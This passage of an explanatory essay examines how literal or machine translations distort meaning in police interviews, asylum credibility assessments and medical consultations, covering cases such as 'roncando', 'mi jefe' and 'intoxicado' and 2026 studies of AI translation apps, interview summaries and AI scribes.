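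### "Roncando"

In October 2024 a Miami homicide detective questioned Damian Valdez-Galloso, a Cuban man accused of killing the reggaeton singer known as El Taiger. They spoke only in Spanish for just over three hours, and Valdez-Galloso maintained his innocence. He described how the victim had struggled to breathe, saying the man was "roncando" and imitating the sound. Peter Kashatus, a translator who works on recordings for criminal cases, describes the interview in a February 2026 article for the American Translators Association.

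Kashatus translates "roncando" as "snoring", its ordinary meaning. He doesn't report that anyone mistranslated it, that software was involved or that the word affected the case. The example shows how a correct translation can mislead someone who reads it out of context. In a one-line summary, "He said the victim was snoring" suggests that the man was asleep. A reader might find the remark callous, or wonder why the suspect thought someone was sleeping through a fatal injury. The suspect's imitation makes the meaning clear, but only to people who watch the video or read a description of what he did.

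*Roncar* is also Caribbean slang, especially in Puerto Rico and in reggaeton lyrics, for bragging or acting tough. In an interview about a reggaeton singer, a translator looking for slang could do harm by translating a description of a dying man's breathing as a provocation. The literal translation was right, but it needed a description of the sound beside it.

Kashatus explains that specialists who make such records set the original words and the translation side by side and keep every "um" and unfinished word, so that "Estaba a-" becomes "I was th-". A reader who doubts a translation can then check it against the original. Kashatus cites a professional association's estimate that each minute of audio takes an hour of work, although the pace varies with the sound quality and the number of speakers. At that rate, Valdez-Galloso's interview would take one person nearly five weeks.

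That cost makes software appealing, along with shortcuts that rely on human interpreters. Lawyers sometimes play a foreign-language recording in court and ask the interpreter on duty to translate it on the spot. The Wisconsin Court System's *Best Practices for Recorded Evidence in a Non-English Language* (2026) sets out the problems with this practice. Figures of speech also cause trouble in asylum statements, but there the official often has only a written record to go back to.

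### A greeting read as a threat

In October 2017, a Palestinian building worker posted a photo on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer at the West Bank site where he worked, with a morning greeting in Arabic as the caption. Facebook's automatic translation turned the greeting into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, as rpstranslations recounts from press reports. Israeli police arrested him and questioned him for several hours, then released him when they discovered the mistake. Facebook apologised.

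The machine made this translation error, which was cruder than the error with "search" because "attack them" is not a possible literal translation of a greeting. The error was dangerous because attackers had used bulldozers before, so a photograph of a man beside one seemed to confirm the threat. By contrast, Leiva's rented car was in plain view, which showed that the trooper's literal question made no sense and may have helped Leiva guess the intended one.

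The police made the second error when, according to the reports, they arrested the man before any Arabic-speaking officer had read the caption. The original words, unlike Wolting's questions, were still on the screen, and anyone who could read Arabic would have seen that the man was saying good morning.

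## Asylum claims where a small change makes an account inconsistent

An asylum applicant has to show a well-founded fear of persecution, but people who flee their countries seldom bring documents that prove what happened to them, so officials rely mostly on what they say. The officials make a credibility assessment, a judgment of whether to believe the account, and one of their main tests is whether the applicant tells the same story each time. A detective who misreads one answer may get one fact wrong, but an asylum official who finds two versions of a fact may stop believing everything else the applicant says.

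### How officials test an account

In *Interpretation, Translation, and Confusion in Refugee Status Determination Procedures*, the anthropologist Anthony Good (2025) describes the process in the UK. Home Office staff hold a screening interview to collect basic information, then a more detailed interview months or even years later to establish the order of events and test the story. If they refuse the claim, they send a letter giving their reasons, usually alleging that the story is inconsistent or conflicts with information about the applicant's country. An applicant who appeals works with a solicitor on a witness statement, and may also see a psychiatrist or doctor who writes a report. At the hearing, a Home Office representative cross-examines the applicant, typically for an hour or two, mainly to find differences between these versions. The judge then decides how much weight to give each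 piece of evidence.

Each stage normally has its own interpreter, and Good estimates that five or more have often contributed by the time a judge hears the case. Officials compare the English versions because they can read only English, so two accurate translations of the same words can look like two different stories. As an invented example, suppose an account contains 20 details an official might check, and each of two interpreters has a 2% chance of changing any one of them. The chance that at least one detail changes is then about 55%.

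Applicants rarely get the chance to notice a small change to their account. Interpreters no longer routinely read the transcript back at the end of the interview, and hearings rarely have an independent person in the room who knows both languages. Under the Home Office's code, interpreters should stay as close to verbatim as English allows, and they need the officer's permission to ask an applicant to clarify an answer.

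Comparing an applicant's accounts makes some sense, because people who have made up a story can forget parts of it and officials often have nothing else to go on. But interpreters can also change an account, and the official can't tell whether the applicant or an interpreter caused a difference.

### "I" and "we"

Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) describes the best-known case of a machine causing such a difference. In 2020 the translator Uma Mirkhail was working with a Pashto-speaking refugee from Afghanistan whose claim a US judge had denied because of a discrepancy. The woman had said in her interviews that she went through a particular event alone, but her written statement seemed to mention other people with her. Mirkhail went over the documents and found that an automated translation tool had changed "I" to "we".

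Strictly speaking, this error is a wrong word, not a pragmatic misreading. It was dangerous because "we" makes sense in most sentences about fleeing, so nobody reading only the English statement would have suspected a mistake. The error came to light only when officials compared the statement with the interviews, and then they blamed the woman.

None of the published accounts explains the mistake, but the software may have read a Pashto word as Dari, Afghanistan's other main language. The Pashto word *mā* is a form of "I" that serves as the subject in many past-tense sentences, such as "I saw them", while a Dari word with the same spelling means "we". Software trained on far more Persian, which includes Dari, than Pashto could have confused them. This is a guess, and it would be wrong if her statement wasn't in Pashto.

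Even the language is uncertain. In PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023), an anonymous translator told nearly the same story about a Dari translation and called it recent. That could be a second case or the same one with some details changed. Every version of the story seems to come from Respond Crisis Translation, a network of more than 2,500 translators that Mirkhail works with. In *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions*, the network adds that the tool changed every "I" in the statement, and that the woman eventually won with the help of its translators.

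Nobody has named the court, the software or the person who used it. The AI Incident Database's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* lists US Citizenship and Immigration Services as the alleged user, but its only source is the Rest of World article, which doesn't identify the agency as the user. Applicants in the United States have to file their statements in English, so someone helping the woman may well have run hers through a translation tool. Mirkhail's account is worth taking seriously because she gave her name and had read the documents. But it can't show how often such errors happen, and translation software has improved a great deal since 2020.

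Muhammed Yaseen, another member of the network, told Rest of World that he would expect at least 40% of decisions on refugees' asylum applications to be wrong if people relied on machines.

### "Mi jefe"

The second well-known case also comes from Respond Crisis Translation, whose founder, Ariel Koren, told the Guardian about a woman fleeing an abusive father she called "mi jefe". According to Futurism's retelling of the Guardian story, a translation app translated this as "my boss" and officials denied her application.

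The usual dictionary translation of *jefe* is "boss", but in colloquial Spanish, especially in Mexico, "mi jefe" also means "my dad" and "mi jefa" means "my mum". This is a pragmatic misreading in the strict sense, because the app gave the dictionary meaning and misidentified the person the speaker meant.

The error could have defeated her claim. If she had spoken of her father in an interview, her statement would have seemed to accuse someone else. The error could also have weakened her legal argument. Asylum requires persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. A lawyer might argue that a father abuses his daughter because she belongs to his family, and treat the family as the social group. That argument is much harder to make about an employer.

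Neither Respond nor Futurism explains which of these led to the refusal, and neither names the court, the date or the app. Respond lists this among the cases it later won. A human interpreter from a country where *jefe* means only "boss" might have made the same mistake, but one in the room could have asked her to clarify why her boss was living in her house.

### Doors, months and brothers

Human interpreters can create discrepancies without making a mistake. Mohammad Shehadeh, a school student in Manchester, questioned two immigration practitioners, a professional interpreter and a standards body for an article on the Refugee Law Initiative's blog. One lawyer had found that a translation gave the Arabic word *bab* as "gate" when it should have been "door", which prolonged an already difficult case. Arabic speakers use *bab* for both, so if an applicant says that soldiers broke down the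 *bab*, one interpreter may say "gate" and another "door", and the account can then seem inconsistent.

This is one lawyer's recollection, and Shehadeh doesn't report how the case ended. The interpreter's testimony is more worrying. The interpreter said that interpreters omit and edit when they are short of time and have no material to prepare from, and thought some of the resulting errors would be an automatic fail in a professional exam. Shehadeh also found that agencies may send interpreters with no qualification.

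Good, who observed many Tamil appeals and could follow some of the Tamil, collected clearer examples. One man told a hearing that he had reached Colombo on 21 September 1999. The Home Office representative pointed out that he had said August in his interview. The man agreed that it was August, gave September again, and then said he must have forgotten. The Tamil month of Avani runs from mid-August to mid-September, so one interpreter can reasonably call it August and another September. Good infers that this caused the confusion, but nobody at the hearing could explain the calendar to the judge.

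Tamil speakers call an older brother *annan* and a younger one *tampi*, with no single word for both, and they also use these words for some cousins. A man told his asylum hearing that two of his brothers had joined the Tamil Tigers, and the Home Office accused him of having mentioned only one before. The interpreter in court had asked whether he had an *annan* or a *tampi* in the movement, and he had answered one of each. If the earlier interpreter asked only about an *annan*, "one" was the correct answer.

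In another case, the Home Office disbelieved a 14-year-old boy because he couldn't say whether his uncle was on his mother's or father's side. It concluded that the man was an agent who had smuggled the boy out of the country. Tamil has several words that interpreters translate as "uncle", and each indicates how the two people are related. The boy had therefore answered the question when he first mentioned the man, but the English translation left that information out.

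A problem like this can be easy to reduce once people know about it. Lawyers in Iranian cases often file a table that converts between the Iranian and Western calendars, though Good has seen confusion persist even with the table.

### What applicants avoid naming

In *The Gory Details*, an article on asylum and traumatic memory, someone who had interviewed applicants recalls that people from some cultures said "my dignity was taken" when they meant sexual violence. A literal translation sounds like a complaint about humiliation. If an applicant who used this phrase later tells a doctor she was raped, an official may think she added the rape to strengthen her claim.

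Interviewers can make this worse by not asking follow-up questions. Good wrote an expert report for a Tamil man he calls KM, who told the Home Office that soldiers had beaten and raped him. The interviewer asked how long they had held him and never returned to the rape. In his witness statement, KM described assaults by two soldiers, one as a rape and the other as a sexual assault. A psychiatrist later wrote that he had been "repeatedly raped". The Home Office refused his claim partly because it counted one rape in the statement and more than one in the psychiatrist's report.

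Good told the tribunal that the distinction between "rape" and "sexual assault" came from the English. One Tamil expression for rape literally means to use force, and another means to violate a woman's chastity, which doesn't fit a male victim. He later realised that the two countries' laws differ too. Sri Lankan law defines rape as something a man does to a woman, so neither soldier had committed rape there, though both had under English law. The judge ruled that Good wasn't qualified to give evidence about Tamil, but took into account that distress had made it hard for KM to describe what happened. KM won his appeal.

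*The Gory Details* also describes a judge who spared an applicant from telling her story aloud. The judge pointed the lawyers to a paragraph of her written statement, asked the applicant whether that was what had really happened, and accepted her "yes". This was humane, but it made her account depend entirely on the English wording of that paragraph.

### "Credible fear"

In the United States, some applicants have to pass a credible fear interview before a judge will hear their claim. Congress created this interview in 1996 as a safeguard in a fast deportation procedure. An asylum officer decides whether there is a "significant possibility" that the person could qualify for asylum. Those who fail can ask an immigration judge to review the decision but otherwise face quick deportation and a five-year ban on returning. Lawyers rarely attend and normally have to stay silent when they do, according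 to *Sites of (Mis)translation* (Augustine-Adams and Núñez, 2021).

The two law professors studied how volunteers prepared Spanish-speaking women for these interviews at a detention centre in Dilley, Texas. The government translates "credible fear" as *temor creíble*. *Lost in Translation in Immigration Detention*, in The Regulatory Review, reports that this phrase is "practically nonexistent in ordinary Spanish usage". The professors searched large collections of Spanish text and found that *temor* appears most often with *Dios* ("God") and suggests reverence. By contrast, English speakers mostly use "fear" for concrete threats such as death or failure.

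The search results are probably the weaker part of the study. A woman in detention asked whether she has *temor* of going home is unlikely to think the officer is asking about God. Confusion over the legal grounds for asylum looks more harmful. Asked about her race, one woman said, "Yes, we are Indigenous. We are Hondurans." Persecution for being Indigenous can be enough to pass the interview, but persecution for being Honduran is not. Another woman had campaigned against a dam in her country, which American law would treat as a political opinion. She saw it as a personal matter because it had nothing to do with parties or elections. If an officer had asked whether anyone had threatened her over her political opinions, she might have said no, even if an interpreter had translated everything perfectly.

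Good gives a similar example from Romania before it joined the EU. British officials would ask applicants whether they could have moved elsewhere in the country, and applicants would say only that they couldn't. They didn't explain that moving required a residence visa from the police they were fleeing, because they didn't know the answer mattered. An interpreter who added the explanation risked a rebuke for giving evidence.

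Augustine-Adams and Núñez observed interview preparation, where a volunteer could still correct a misunderstanding, but not the interviews themselves. Most applicants pass, and the study doesn't count how many of the others failed because of a misunderstanding.

### A letter translated with ChatGPT

On 5 October 2026 a British tribunal decided an asylum appeal in which a supporting witness had used ChatGPT to translate his letter. The barrister Matthew Lee quotes the relevant paragraphs in *AA v SOSHD* (2026). The witness, YR, wrote that he had known the appellant in Egypt and that the man was a distinguished member of the Muslim Brotherhood. Judge CJ Williams noticed that the letter ended with an offer to adapt it into a formal affidavit or give it "more neutral wording".

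YR had first told the judge that his daughter translated the letter. When Williams asked directly about AI, YR replied that he had written it in Arabic, used ChatGPT to translate it, and had his daughter compare the two versions. Williams thought it unfortunate that the tribunal had to notice this, rather than YR's own solicitors, who had filed the letter.

Judge Williams did not decide how much weight an AI translation deserves. He recorded that Mr Lack, who was arguing against the witness's evidence, did not suggest it should count for less because of ChatGPT, given that a person had been involved. Another representative could make that argument, and a decision at this level doesn't bind other judges.

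The daughter's check deserved more scrutiny than it got. She compared the English with the Arabic but left in a closing sentence that can't have come from her father's letter. She may have checked the rest carefully and taken the ending for a formality, but a checker who lets through a whole added sentence could easily miss a change of emphasis.

Emphasis mattered in this case because Lack objected that YR's evidence went beyond what the appellant had said about his own involvement. If YR's Arabic was the kind of generous praise common in letters of support, "distinguished member" might have been a stronger claim in English than he intended. He might also have meant exactly that, and an independent translator could have told the judge which it was.

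### AI summaries of asylum interviews

Officials can also create a new version of an account by summarising the interview. The Home Office tested its summary tool in 2024, before rolling it out to all asylum caseworkers. The department's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trials in the same two offices. In the first, 60 caseworkers used summaries and 15 did not. In the second, 45 used them and 15 did not. Across both trials, caseworkers logged 334 cases with summaries and 95 without. Those with summaries reported spending 23 minutes (32%) less on each transcript.

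Specialists read every summary first, and the 9% that the Home Office removed never reached a caseworker. The Home Office then checked a sample of decisions from both groups and found that similar proportions met its standards, so it concluded that the tool had not affected the quality of decisions. But the trial could not show what happens when a caseworker relies on one of the removed summaries.

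Caseworkers now use the tool without that protection. Illingworth reports that 45 of 203 summaries failed, or 22%. The trial's rate was 9%, and the gap is too large to be chance, though it could be explained if the Home Office changed its marking or picked out difficult cases. If those 203 are the 0.3% that Open Rights Group found experts had checked between April and July, the tool produced roughly 70,000 summaries in those months. At the same failure rate, about 15,000 of them would have been faulty.

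Ministers and campaigners both cite a third figure, that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. It appears to come from a survey that 26 caseworkers answered, so it would represent six people.

Suppose an asylum applicant tells his interviewer, "My neighbour phoned and said soldiers had come to the house. I think it was the Tuesday." A summary might read "Soldiers came to his house on Tuesday." This leaves out "I think" and the fact that he heard the news from his neighbour. At his appeal, he explains that he wasn't at home and isn't sure of the day. To anyone who has worked from the summary, he seems to be changing his story.

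The choice of verb matters too. "She admitted that she had not gone to the police" makes an ordinary answer sound like a concession, and "he claimed" suggests doubt where "he said" does not. A summary of KM's interview that left out the questions might have read "He alleges rape but gave no details". This would be true, but it would make the missing details seem like his fault when the interviewer had not asked for them.

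The transcript is one interpreter's English version of the applicant's account, and a summary adds another version. Good warns that each extra author adds apparent discrepancies to an account, which officials then attribute to the applicant. This applies to software as well as to psychiatrists. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) argues that summarising interviews with people whose first language isn't English adds risks of inaccuracy and misinterpretation.

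The Home Office maintains that the tools only help caseworkers navigate interview records and policy information. But in the trial, some caseworkers complained that the summaries had no references to the transcript. According to a legal opinion reported by the Electronic Immigration Network, the tools write new text for the decision-maker rather than just indexing the existing material. References would make doubtful lines much easier to check. It would help even more if caseworkers had to quote the transcript, not the summary, whenever they accuse someone of inconsistency.

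More evidence may be coming. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the official who inspects the immigration system has asked Open Rights Group for information while choosing next year's inspection topics. The inspector had already found that one of the tools varied in effectiveness and reliability. The Home Office says it is committed to publishing updated evaluations.

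### Delay, scarce interpreters and rare languages

Officials have good reasons to want these tools. Interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, and a tired caseworker who skims one can also miss an "I think". If the tool wrote 70,000 summaries in four months and saved 23 minutes on each, it freed nearly 27,000 hours, about what forty full-time caseworkers work in that time. People waiting for a decision also benefit. In the United States, the backlog stood at 1.6 million asylum applications in December 2022, PBS News Hour reported.

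The time saved by summaries has to be weighed against the time lost to wrong refusals. In April 2025 British asylum appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. Summaries don't shorten that wait, and a faulty one could lead to a wrong refusal that someone then has to appeal. The Home Office's evaluation measured minutes saved on reading but not whether the tool changed the number of successful appeals, which would be the better test.

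The main argument for machine translation is the shortage of human translators. Tarjimly, a nonprofit that connects refugees with volunteer translators, received four times as many requests for Afghan languages in 2022 as the year before. Its chief operations officer, Sara Haj-Hassan, told Rest of World that nobody should rely on machine translations without human review, which would still allow a volunteer to correct a machine's draft. YR's letter is a modest example of the benefit, since without ChatGPT he would have had to find a translator or leave the whole job to his daughter.

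People who speak rare languages may have no good alternative to machine translation. Becker (2026) describes a scenario in which a woman in American immigration detention can't talk to the staff or doctors and thinks about giving up and going home. Every government record lists her as a Spanish speaker, though Spanish isn't her language. The interpreter the government eventually finds speaks a slightly different variant of her language, and small mistranslations help persuade the judge that she isn't credible. For her, even a rough machine translation on the first day might be better than months of being unable to communicate, at least for asking to see a doctor.

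An inconsistency introduced by translation software would be a poor basis for judging an applicant's credibility. The software is usually weakest in languages with little text online, and developers tend to leave these languages out of their tests. The news site Context reports that models often translate them through English or another widely written language, so an account may be translated twice even though the reader sees only one translation. It is also hardest to find people who can check translations from these languages. In 2023 Google Translate still treated Dari as part of Persian, though millions of people speak it. For a language with a few thousand speakers, the applicant may be the only person at the hearing who could spot a mistake, but they can't read the English.

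## Symptoms, politeness and "intoxicado" in medical interviews

Doctors usually have no reason to doubt a patient's story, so a misread answer in a medical interview does harm mostly by leading the doctor to the wrong diagnosis, and seldom by damaging anyone's credibility. In the best-known case, a family's remark about a hamburger helped persuade doctors in Florida that an 18-year-old had taken an overdose.

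### The Ramirez case

On 22 January 1980 Willie Ramirez developed a severe headache, and he was in a coma when he arrived at the hospital. Working Immigrants' *An intoxicating error* (2016), which summarises research by Gail Price-Wise, reports that his mother and his girlfriend's mother blamed the lunch he had eaten at a newly opened Wendy's. They thought he was *intoxicado*, which in Cuban Spanish describes someone who is ill from something they ate or drank. The doctors thought they meant he was intoxicated with drugs.

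They treated him for an overdose and sent him to intensive care with a diagnosis of "probable intentional drug overdose". Nobody called in a neurologist for two days, while he was bleeding into his brain. Van Kempen (2007), in *Legal Risks of Ineffective Communication*, traces the bleeding to an artery that had been defective since birth. Ramirez regained consciousness after the right treatment but could no longer use his arms or legs. Van Kempen puts the settlement at more than $71 million. A 1983 newspaper headline listed in Clinical Monster's *Cyra Whaa?!* gives the figure as "up to" $71 million, probably because the money was for lifelong care and the total depended on how long he lived.

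People made this mistake without software or a professional interpreter. Accounts differ on who spoke to the doctors. Smith (2013), in *Why interpreters and translators matter so much*, says that a bilingual person translated the word as "intoxicated". Clancy (2012), in *Tool Helps Hospital Staff Improve Communications for Patients with Limited English Skills*, explains that the family didn't ask for an interpreter because Ramirez's 15-year-old girlfriend was giving the doctor some information in English. Ramirez's mother told Price-Wise that she spoke to the doctor herself, in English, and said that the hamburger "intoxicated" her son and that he had taken no alcohol or drugs. One of the doctors came from Bolivia, where people don't use "intoxicado" in the Cuban sense.

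The word "intoxicado" was only part of the reason for the misdiagnosis, though the case is often told as the story of that single word. If the mother remembered correctly, she had named the hamburger and ruled out drugs, so the doctor had enough context to work out what she meant. *Intoxicado* (Zhang, 2017) quotes Price-Wise as writing that the physical examination also initially pointed to an overdose. Price-Wise's *An Intoxicating Error* adds that the girlfriend mentioned an argument with Ramirez, which would have made a deliberate overdose seem more likely.

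An accurate translation would also have given the doctors a wrong diagnosis, since Ramirez didn't have food poisoning. But food poisoning is a poor explanation for a coma in a healthy teenager, so the doctors might have kept looking for the cause.

The family's politeness also mattered. According to Clancy, they knew Ramirez didn't use drugs but were reluctant to contradict a doctor, who could easily have taken their silence for agreement.

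A machine might have made the same mistake. In *When Intoxicado ≠ Intoxicated*, DeCamp looked the word up in Google Translate and SYSTRANet in 2017, and both gave "intoxicated". A program translating a whole sentence would at least have the mention of the hamburger as context, although the doctor had that too.

### What patients and doctors play down

Patients often make pain sound milder than it is, to avoid seeming to complain or waste the doctor's time. In an invented example, an elderly woman with chest pain tells a doctor, "Tengo un dolorcito aquí, pero no es nada." The literal translation is "I have a little pain here, but it's nothing." Spanish speakers use the ending *-ito* for small things, but also to soften what they say. A doctor who reads the translation may write down "mild pain". The doctor would probably learn more by asking what the pain stops her from doing than from her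 description or a score out of ten, which she could also keep low out of politeness.

Doctors play things down too, usually to reassure. An interviewee in *Moving towards culturally competent health systems for migrants*, a study in Malaysia and Thailand, described a migrant worker in Malaysia who needed a lump removed. The doctor told him not to worry because it was "just a small cut". He expected something minor and only learned that it was surgery when the hospital admitted him. An accurate translation of the doctor's words could have made this misunderstanding more likely.

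Patients may also say "yes" without understanding, as some suspects do in police interviews. *Impacts of language barriers on healthcare access and quality*, a study of Afaan Oromoo speakers in Addis Ababa, quotes an unnamed doctor who had operated on a girl's lung. The staff used an untrained interpreter to give the family an appointment to have her chest tube removed, and they believed the family had understood everything. The family came back after three months with the girl critically ill, and she needed a second operation. The doctor blamed the lack of a professional interpreter. But the staff could also have used teach-back, which means asking the family to repeat the instructions in their own words, as British police ask suspects to do with the caution.

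Doctors can face legal consequences when patients consent without understanding. Van Kempen recounts the case of Rita Quintero, a Tarahumara woman from Mexico whom a Kansas hospital held for 12 years and treated with psychiatric drugs. Her doctors had explained the treatment in English and Spanish, and she spoke little of either. They argued that this met the requirement of informed consent, but the court disagreed and allowed her to sue. Once somebody found an interpreter for her language, it turned out that she wasn't mentally ill.

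### Idioms of distress and indirect talk

Anthropologists use the term "idioms of distress" for ways of expressing suffering that people in a community share, and that often don't correspond to any one diagnosis. A Spanish speaker who says "sufro de nervios" may be describing months of worry, sadness, poor sleep, headaches and stomach trouble, often brought on by family problems. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual lists *nervios* among its cultural concepts of distress. "I suffer from nerves" is a correct translation but sounds trivial in English, and a doctor could take "I'm nervous" to mean that the patient is afraid of the appointment. "I have an anxiety disorder" would be worse, because the interpreter would be making a diagnosis. It is safer to keep the Spanish word and let the doctor ask what it means for this patient.

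Everyday descriptions of symptoms cause similar trouble. A patient at a lung clinic in Taiwan said in Chinese that their head kept feeling *zhàngzhàng de*, which suggests pressure or heaviness. Google Translate's Japanese version meant that the head was physically swollen. Chao, Huang and colleagues recorded this example for a study of translation tools. A doctor relying on the Japanese would have looked for a swelling and, finding none, might have thought the patient was imagining things.

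Patients are often most indirect about suicide, sex and violence, where a missed meaning can be most dangerous. A man on a hospital ward who says "Ya no quiero estar aquí" ("I don't want to be here any more") may want to go home, or he may want to die. The literal English is just as ambiguous, so a nurse who hears it can ask which he means. An interpreter or a summary that changes it to "He wants to be discharged" removes the warning. A woman who tells her doctor that her husband "se pone nervioso" ("gets nervous") when he drinks may mean that he hits her. Some asylum applicants described sexual violence by saying that someone had taken their dignity, and a patient might say the same to a gynaecologist.

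A relative is a particularly bad choice of interpreter in these cases. The woman can hardly explain what she meant if her husband is interpreting, and Van Kempen notes that many patients choose not to tell their families what they tell their doctors.

### Counting interpreters' errors

The most widely quoted counts of interpreting errors come from a 2003 study by the American paediatrician Glenn Flores and colleagues, who recorded Spanish-speaking families' visits to doctors. They found 396 errors in 13 visits and judged that 63% could have affected the child's care. The share was 77% for errors by untrained interpreters, such as nurses and an 11-year-old sibling, and 53% for errors by hospital interpreters. One interpreter told a mother to put an oral antibiotic into her child's ears, and another told a mother not to answer personal questions.

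For a study published in 2012, Flores and colleagues analysed 57 visits to emergency departments and counted 1,884 errors. They judged 12% of the professionals' errors to be potentially harmful, compared with 22% for untrained interpreters and 20% when nobody interpreted. (The review *Bridging the Language Gap in Healthcare* runs the two studies together and reports 396 errors in 57 visits.)

Both studies found slightly more than 30 errors per visit, but the share judged potentially harmful to the patient was 63% in one and 18% in the other. The visits may have differed, and so may the criteria for harm. The comparisons between interpreters within each study are therefore more trustworthy than the percentages.

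In the 2012 study, professionals with at least 100 hours of training did best. Only 2% of their errors were potentially harmful, and years of experience made no significant difference. Among court interpreters in Australia, Yi and colleagues found that experience made a difference and training did not, but nearly all of those interpreters had the same training.

Flores and colleagues sorted errors into omissions, additions, substitutions, the interpreter's own opinions, and words that were wrong or didn't exist. A coder who noticed a missing "I think" would count it as an omission and probably rate it harmless. So these studies are good evidence that professional interpreters are safer with doses and allergies, but they don't show how many of the patients' hedges the interpreters kept.

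Many patients get no interpreter. *Understanding how language barriers in the paediatric emergency care setting influences safety* cites an Australian study of 78 emergency visits by 34 patients with limited English. The records mentioned an interpreter at only one visit, although staff may have used others without recording it. *Medical Interpreting Services for Refugees in Canada* cites an analysis that linked 2.5% of the malpractice claims it reviewed in four US states to inadequate interpreting. That figure must understate the harm, because patients who struggle to talk to their doctors also struggle to find a lawyer.

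### AI interpreting in the clinic

Without software, then, many clinics have only a relative to interpret, or nobody. Doctors have started using translation apps for that reason, and in 2026 researchers published several comparisons of these apps with trained interpreters.

*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) compares translations of 14 passages of American doctors' speech from recorded appointments, each about 80 words long, with the "ums" left in. An investigator read the passages into Google Translate's voice mode, which translated them into Amharic, Arabic, Burmese, Spanish, Swahili and Vietnamese. Trained interpreters translated the original recordings into the same languages. Other translators, who hadn't seen the originals, translated everything back into English, and a clinician who didn't know which versions came from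 the app judged whether the errors mattered medically.

The app made clinically significant errors in 28 of its 84 translations (33%), and the interpreters in 4 of theirs (5%). The app got 2 of 14 Spanish passages and 8 of 14 Burmese passages seriously wrong. The Amharic interpreter made three of the interpreters' four serious errors, so the 5% depends heavily on whom the researchers hired. In Burmese and Swahili, more of the app's passages were marked clinically wrong than linguistically wrong, which is odd because the clinician was supposed to review only passages with a language error.

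A doctor said "every morning even if you don't have a headache", and the app's version came back as "If you don't have a headache every morning." Without "even", an instruction to take a medicine regardless of symptoms became a condition. In another passage the doctor said "it could be ah a cyst", which came back as "It might be a swelling", keeping the doctor's hedge but replacing "cyst" with a less specific word.

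Feinberg and colleagues describe hedging, politeness and implicature as central to how patients understand their illness, but they did not score them. They tested only doctors' speech, so the study can't show how the app would handle a patient who plays down her pain.

In *Evaluating LingualAI*, Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested how well LingualAI, an app that their own university in Houston built for hospitals, translates between English and Spanish in both directions. Actors performed three scripted ear, nose and throat appointments with 33 lines in all, and nine bilingual clinicians rated recordings of the app and of certified interpreters on a five-point scale. The researchers had decided in advance to count the app as good enough on any quality where it was clearly less than 0.3 points behind the interpreters.

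The app met this standard for meaning (4.70 against 4.82 for the interpreters), medical terms and completeness. It fell short on cultural appropriateness (4.49 against 4.89) and on every measure of voice. The fluency gap was more than one point. The app delivered a reassuring remark about swelling in a stiff, mechanical rhythm, which might not comfort a worried patient.

Unlike most studies, this one scored tone of voice, but it did not score hedges or idioms separately. Actors reading a script have little reason to hesitate or be evasive. The clinicians' ratings agreed only modestly, and some clinicians may have recognised the synthetic voice and marked it down. The good score for meaning is encouraging, but only for clear Spanish sentences in a quiet room.

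*Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* (Chao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the three tools on 2,450 utterances from 20 real appointments at heart and lung clinics in Taiwan. The researchers typed the transcripts into GPT-4o and Google Translate, and had an assistant read them aloud to UD Talk, a Japanese captioning app. Eight medical interpreters then rated 40 of the utterances for whether the Japanese conveyed what the speaker meant in context. The median score was 5 out of 5 for GPT-4o and 2 for each of the other tools.

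This is the closest any of the three studies came to scoring pragmatic meaning, but the result is not an error rate, because an investigator chose the 40 utterances after leaving out those that all the systems had translated identically. GPT-4o, unlike Google Translate, was also told who was speaking and in what kind of clinic. That is fair, since GPT-4o can use such information, but it makes it hard to tell how much better the model itself is.

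One published example shows why even a highly rated translation should be checked. A patient's relative, speaking Chinese, stumbled over a word and then said that the patient's kidney numbers were really very bad and that he really couldn't have any more injections. Google Translate took the stumble literally and mentioned his "index finger". GPT-4o got the kidneys right, but in its Japanese translation the relative says that they "were told" injections were absolutely out of the question. The Chinese doesn't mention anyone telling them this. The relative may have been repeating a doctor's advice, or just pleading on the patient's behalf. The expert commentary praises the medical term but doesn't mention the addition.

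The interpreters liked that GPT-4o often made implicit meaning explicit and tidied up broken sentences, because human interpreters do that too. By Hale's standard of accuracy, this is risky whether a human or GPT-4o does it. A Japanese-speaking doctor would hear a report of medical advice and might never ask whose opinion it was.

Models more capable than GPT-4o may well make fewer errors of every kind, but none of the three studies would have detected a system that translated the medical facts perfectly but dropped every "maybe".

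Hospitals could also give human interpreters software to help them. In *Integrating automatic speech recognition into remote healthcare interpreting* (2025), a pilot study, interpreters could see an automatic transcript while they worked, but it sometimes misled them. When the software left out "oedema", for instance, an interpreter said "allergies". When it wrote "congestive portfolio" for "congestive failure", the interpreter left out the heart failure. In another example, the interpreter reversed the meaning even though the transcript was correct.

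Some services have adopted machine translation with much less testing. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) reports on a visit to an American emergency call centre that translates text messages to 911 in 55 languages. The supplier had given the staff no evaluation data, and no human translator checks the messages. The system handled only formal written Arabic, which people rarely use in texts, and could not read Nepali in the Latin alphabet, which most local Nepali speakers use. People who text the service aren't told that a machine is translating and can't see the translation, though many would know enough English to spot a mistake in it.

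### When AI writes the doctor's notes

Doctors increasingly use AI scribes, programs that record an appointment and write the notes. When an interpreter is present, the program picks up both languages and must select which version to write down. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, tested how two scribes handle interpreting mistakes. Medical students acted out five appointments in English and Spanish from a script with 20 deliberate interpreting errors, and the researchers played the recordings to the scribes.

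One scribe copied 11 of the 20 interpreting errors into its notes, and the other copied 12. The first copied 8 of the 10 errors in patients' speech and 3 of the 10 in doctors' speech, while the second copied all 10 in patients' speech and 2 in doctors' speech. They copied fewer of the errors in doctors' speech presumably because they could follow the English directly. Sometimes a scribe also used the patient's Spanish to correct the interpreter. When the student interpreter left out a child's wheezing, one scribe still put it in the notes.

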